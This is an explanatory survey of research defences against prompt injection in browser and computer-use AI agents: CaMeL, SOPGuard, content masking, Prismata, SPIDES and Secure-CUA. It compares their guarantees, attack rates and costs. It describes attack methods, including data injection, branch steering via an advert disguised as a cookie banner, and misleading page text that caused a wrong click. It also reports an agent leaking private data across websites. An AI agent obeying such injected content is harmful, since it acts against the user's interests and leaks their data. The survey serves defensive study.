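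Replacing Bob's address is data injection, which *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) defines as supplying malicious data that doesn't explicitly tell the agent to perform a task. For example, a user might ask an agent to search for news and email a summary to a colleague. If one article contains a false claim or a link to a fraudulent website, the agent may pass it on while doing what the user asked.

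*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) defines instruction injection as making the model mistake malicious data for an instruction. Data injection is harder to prevent, because a model that never made this mistake could still treat a false claim in an email as true.

Tracking the source of a fact also becomes difficult once a model has processed it. In an ordinary program, the code determines which inputs affect each output, but in a language model every input can affect the output. The safe option is to treat everything a model writes as derived from everything it has read. Once a model has read one stranger's email, everything it writes for the rest of the task must then be treated as untrusted. These systems therefore try to keep untrusted text out of the planning model's input.

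### Why screens are harder to plan for

CaMeL can check a call to a "send email" tool because the tool's purpose and arguments are clear. A computer-use agent mostly clicks at positions on a screen, and the same click might log the user in, delete a file or open an advert. Such an agent also normally looks at the screen before choosing each step, but CaMeL's planning model is not allowed to see the screen.

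In January 2026, Foerster and colleagues addressed this by having the planning model write down in advance what to do in each situation it could foresee. For example, the plan might be to open a browser if none is open, then close a cookie banner if one is covering the page. While the plan runs, a quarantined model checks the screen for these conditions, and ordinary software follows the matching branch.

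This requires much longer plans. The average plan on AgentDojo had 52 lines of code and 4 branches, compared with 213 lines and 40 branches for computer use. About half of a plan was fallbacks the agent did not need on a given run.

The researchers tested their protected agent on 109 tasks that an ordinary agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved. They reported that it solved 57% of them when it could try up to five plans, but only 28% with one plan. The 57% figure assumes that the successful plan can be recognised, which is harder in real use than on a benchmark with automatic grading. The protected agent used 1.9 times as many tokens as the unprotected one. FIDES reached similar performance in this setting but used nearly 30 times as many, because it called the planning model again at every step with the full history.

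*Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of planning doesn't transfer to the web, where the agent needs to see a page to know what its buttons do. Foerster and colleagues disagree, and conclude that many computer tasks depend less on what the agent finds than they seem to. A later test in *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) favours the *Prismata* view. The computer-use version of CaMeL completed 13% of 400 website tasks, while an ordinary agent completed 55%.

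### Branch steering

An attacker cannot add a step to CaMeL's plan, but may be able to influence which branch the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker puts false content on the screen so that the quarantined model gives an answer that sends the agent down a harmful branch the plan permits.

They demonstrated it with an advert that looked like a cookie banner. The plan told the agent to close cookie banners, so the agent clicked on the advert and went to the attacker's website. Alice's task included clicking on a cookie banner but not opening that website.

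One defence compared the screenshot with the page's underlying structure. It caught simple adverts in frames labelled "Advertisement", but missed more elaborate ones that could also imitate a cookie frame in that structure. The other defence used a second model to check the first one's answer, but could not reliably distinguish fake banners from real ones without also blocking legitimate actions. Both defences missed adverts whose pixels had been slightly changed to make the first model return a plausible explanation and position.

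Choudhary and colleagues found a further attack that does not manipulate the plan's branches. They asked the computer-use version of CaMeL to upvote a post on a discussion site. Text on the page misled the model that locates buttons. In four out of five runs, the program executed the right line but the agent clicked in the wrong place and downvoted a different post.

These attacks give the attacker much less control than ordinary prompt injection. An attacker who wants to redirect a bank transfer has to find a plan that includes a transfer and mislead the agent at several points. The step that handles cookie banners is an easy target because almost every browsing plan includes it.

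### SOPGuard and text that crosses between websites

Researchers then turned to browsers, where the agent can't avoid looking at pages. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) first tested for leaks between websites by having agents handle private information on one page and then visit a second page containing an injection. ChatGPT Atlas copied the private information into the second page in 99 of 150 runs.

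The SOPGuard defence labels everything the agent reads with its origin. When the agent is about to type text into a page from a different origin, SOPGuard pauses and prompts the user. If a review on a camping shop's page leads the agent to try to enter a login code from Alice's email there, she sees a warning that data is moving from her mail provider to the shop.

SOPGuard stopped every leak in the researchers' benchmark and made tasks only 2% to 6% slower. However, it relies on the agent's own model to work out which pages a piece of text came from. The better models' labels overlapped the correct ones by at least 95% on average. But a model that a web page has fooled may also be wrong about where a piece of text came from, so this part of the defence is probabilistic.

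SOPGuard also does not check anything that happens within one website, so it would let the agent copy Alice's home address from her account page into a public review on the same shop's site.

### Hiding the reviews

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev et al., 2026) describes a defence that removes untrusted text from a page before the agent sees it. On a camping shop's website, the agent would see the menus, the official product descriptions and a placeholder marked "review". If it needs to know whether a customer's tent leaked, it asks a quarantined model, which can answer only with yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. None of these answers can carry an order such as "open this website".

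The guarantee holds only if the website's owner is honest and every untrusted part of the page is labelled correctly. On the researchers' own test sites, the protected agents completed about as many tasks as unprotected ones, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. When the researchers added injections, no attack succeeded. Some tasks require the text itself, such as finding out what feature a user is requesting. For these, the quarantined model can return text if the user approves it first.

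A dishonest review can still produce a false answer, but it can't change the answers about other reviews because the software processes each one separately. If the agent has to pick one seller from a list, though, a single false answer may be enough to make it pick the attacker.

Prismata, the system from Villa and colleagues, also hides content but doesn't need the website's cooperation. It relies on the Document Object Model (DOM), the tree of nested elements from which the browser builds a page. For each button, a model receives only the user's task and the elements that enclose the button, then decides whether the task requires that button. If Alice wants a tent, Prismata disables the button for changing her password. A malicious review elsewhere on the page can't affect that decision because the model never receives the review.

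An attacker's text sometimes encloses a button, so Prismata also labels the page from the outside in, and elements inside an untrusted section can never regain trust. A heading such as "Reviews" usually reveals what follows before the model reaches it. In a sample of about 90,000 pieces of untrusted content from real websites, only 0.1% enclosed a control and had no such clue before them. Language models labelled the sample, so the figure is an estimate.

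Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7% in tests with fake pop-ups. It is not designed to stop a false review from influencing which tent the agent buys, because reading reviews is part of the task.

### SPIDES and Secure-CUA

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined hidden content with information-flow control for both trust and secrecy in *SPIDES*. Most of them worked at Microsoft, some as interns. In SPIDES, a user lists the websites whose operators they trust, and those operators put two labels on each part of their pages. One label records whether the operator vouches for the content, and the other lists which websites may receive it. SPIDES treats everything on other websites as untrusted.

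The agent sees trusted public content and finds the rest hidden in variables. It can reveal a variable, but SPIDES then marks everything the agent has in its input as untrusted or confidential to match. Two rules restrict what happens next:

- On a trusted website, where Alice may have an account, the agent can click, navigate or submit a form only if nothing untrusted has influenced it.
- The agent can send data to a website if nothing untrusted has influenced it, or if the data's label permits that website to receive it.

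If an action breaks the rules, SPIDES prompts Alice to approve it. For example, if the agent reveals some reviews and uses them to choose a tent, adding the tent to her basket requires her approval because text written by strangers influenced the choice.

The researchers tested SPIDES in a network of 28 artificial websites, assuming that a model obeys any malicious instruction it reads. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, but under the same assumption 53% to 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, mostly by staying within one website or causing harmful actions that moved no data. Content masking stopped every instruction injection but allowed 43% to 63% of data injections.

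Secure-CUA, from researchers at Google and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, uses a model-written program as CaMeL does, but writes a new one for every step. Suppose a shop owner asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's description, and the review contains an instruction to paste it into the title instead. The planning model sees the page with the review hidden and writes a program that puts the hidden text in the description field. Another model then finds that field on the same masked page. Ordinary software inserts the review only after the field has been found.

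The review can therefore determine the text but not its destination. Masking the page for the model that finds the field also prevents the misplaced click that Choudhary and colleagues demonstrated against CaMeL. The proofs of these properties apply to an idealised version of the system. The main experiment covered only harmless pages, so it measures usefulness and not resistance to attack.

### The browser systems compared

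The attack rates in the table come from different tests. The figures for tasks completed compare each protected agent with an unprotected one.

| System | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOPGuard, Wang and colleagues | The model correctly identifies where text came from | No text moves between websites without approval | 0% in its own test, 53–73% in the SPIDES test | About the same | 2–6% more time |
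| Content masking, Nikolić and colleagues | Honest site owners and correct labels | Untrusted text cannot give the agent orders | 0% in its own test, 5–7% in the SPIDES test | About the same in its own test | 1.05–1.84 times the price |
| Prismata, Villa and colleagues | An honest site and text-based attacks | The agent can use only controls that a model judged necessary | 0.7% | 27%, against 30% | About 1.5 times the price |
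| SPIDES, Zverev and colleagues | Correct labels, and accounts only on trusted sites | Untrusted text cannot cause important actions or leaks without approval | 0% | 67–86%, against 58–91% | About twice the price |
| Secure-CUA, Choudhary and colleagues | An honest app developer and correct labels | Untrusted text affects actions only in ways fixed beforehand | Not measured | 54%, against 55% | 10% more tokens, about 3 times the time |

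SPIDES is the only one of the five with a general rule against acting on false facts, and it relies on the user to apply that rule. It can show Alice that an account number came from an unverified invoice, but not whether the number is wrong. Secure-CUA controls where a false number can go, but if the task is to copy that number into a payment list, it still ends up there.

### Who writes the labels and policies

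Website owners are the natural choice to label their pages, because they know which parts contain text from strangers. This may take little work, since Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to cover the untrusted parts of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. Zverev and colleagues compare the labels with the accessibility information that many websites already provide.

But website owners also need a reason to label their content. Amazon has gone to court to keep Perplexity's assistant off its site, so it is unlikely to label its reviews for that assistant's benefit. A single omission can also undo the guarantee, because SPIDES treats unlabelled content on a trusted website as trusted. If a shop adds a comment section and forgets to label it, strangers can give the agent orders again.

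A model can label pages instead. Nikolić and colleagues removed all the text from each page first, so that injected instructions couldn't affect the labelling. The model missed no groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, but missed about 6% on Booking.com and 8% on GitLab. Automatic labels make these systems usable on far more websites, but security then depends on a model's accuracy again.

Someone also has to write the policies. SPIDES avoids much of this work by using the same fixed rules for 16 browser tools in every task. CaMeL's policies are more specific, so a developer or company has to decide who may receive what. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes generating a policy from the user's request and then formally verifying that it enforces the intended limits, but acknowledges that checking whether a policy captures what the user meant is still an open research problem.

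### How often the user has to decide

SPIDES asked for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task, and SOPGuard 0.22 times. A user whose agent completes ten tasks a day would therefore get about 18 requests with SPIDES and 2 with SOPGuard. SOPGuard asks less often because it checks less. When Zverev and colleagues made the other systems ask for approval whenever necessary to match SPIDES's guarantees, SPIDES generally completed more tasks than they did with the same small number of requests.

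The SPIDES tests assumed a perfect user who approves every legitimate request and refuses every malicious one. Because of approval fatigue, SPIDES would probably stop fewer attacks in practice. Content masking, Prismata and Secure-CUA mostly avoid this problem by blocking actions or hiding text instead of asking the user.

### Whether the guarantees are worth the cost

Some of Anthropic's models, with all their safeguards on, have withstood every attack in the company's 2026 browser test. If injections almost never succeed, it may not be worth paying twice as much, or waiting three times as long, for an agent that completes slightly fewer tasks. Research on these defences doesn't address this trade-off directly. SPIDES's tests assume the model obeys every malicious instruction it reads, so they can't show how much protection SPIDES adds to a model that usually refuses.

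*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that attackers have repeatedly got past defences inside the model, first in image recognition and then in language models, without much extra effort. A guarantee enforced by ordinary code still holds when someone invents a new kind of injection or the company switches models.

Better models also make these systems more practical. In the tests of content masking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed tasks at lower cost than Sonnet 4.5. Foerster and colleagues found that the quality of the planning model mattered more than which model operated the screen. As models improve, security guarantees may therefore become both easier to provide and less necessary.

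The two approaches work best together. Nikolić and colleagues would use detectors and similar defences on unfamiliar websites, where nobody has provided trustworthy labels. Foerster and colleagues expect any defence against branch steering to be probabilistic, so a model that is hard to deceive would help CaMeL too. The stricter systems are easiest to justify when an agent handles payments or private messages, because the harm from one successful attack can far outweigh the extra computing. They add little for an agent that only reads public pages.

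### What browsers and operating systems use today

No major browser or operating system appears to use full information-flow control for its agent. Zverev and colleagues write that most defences against prompt injection in use are probabilistic.

Chrome comes closest, with a critic partly based on CaMeL and limits on which websites the agent can use. But the model that plans the actions still reads untrusted text, and Chrome's published design doesn't track an individual value as it moves from an email to a payment form. Microsoft Execution Containers don't do this either.

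The research systems are available mainly as code for other developers. Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard into a version of BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, and Microsoft has published the code for FIDES and SPIDES. SPIDES needs labels from websites, so a browser maker could not introduce it alone.
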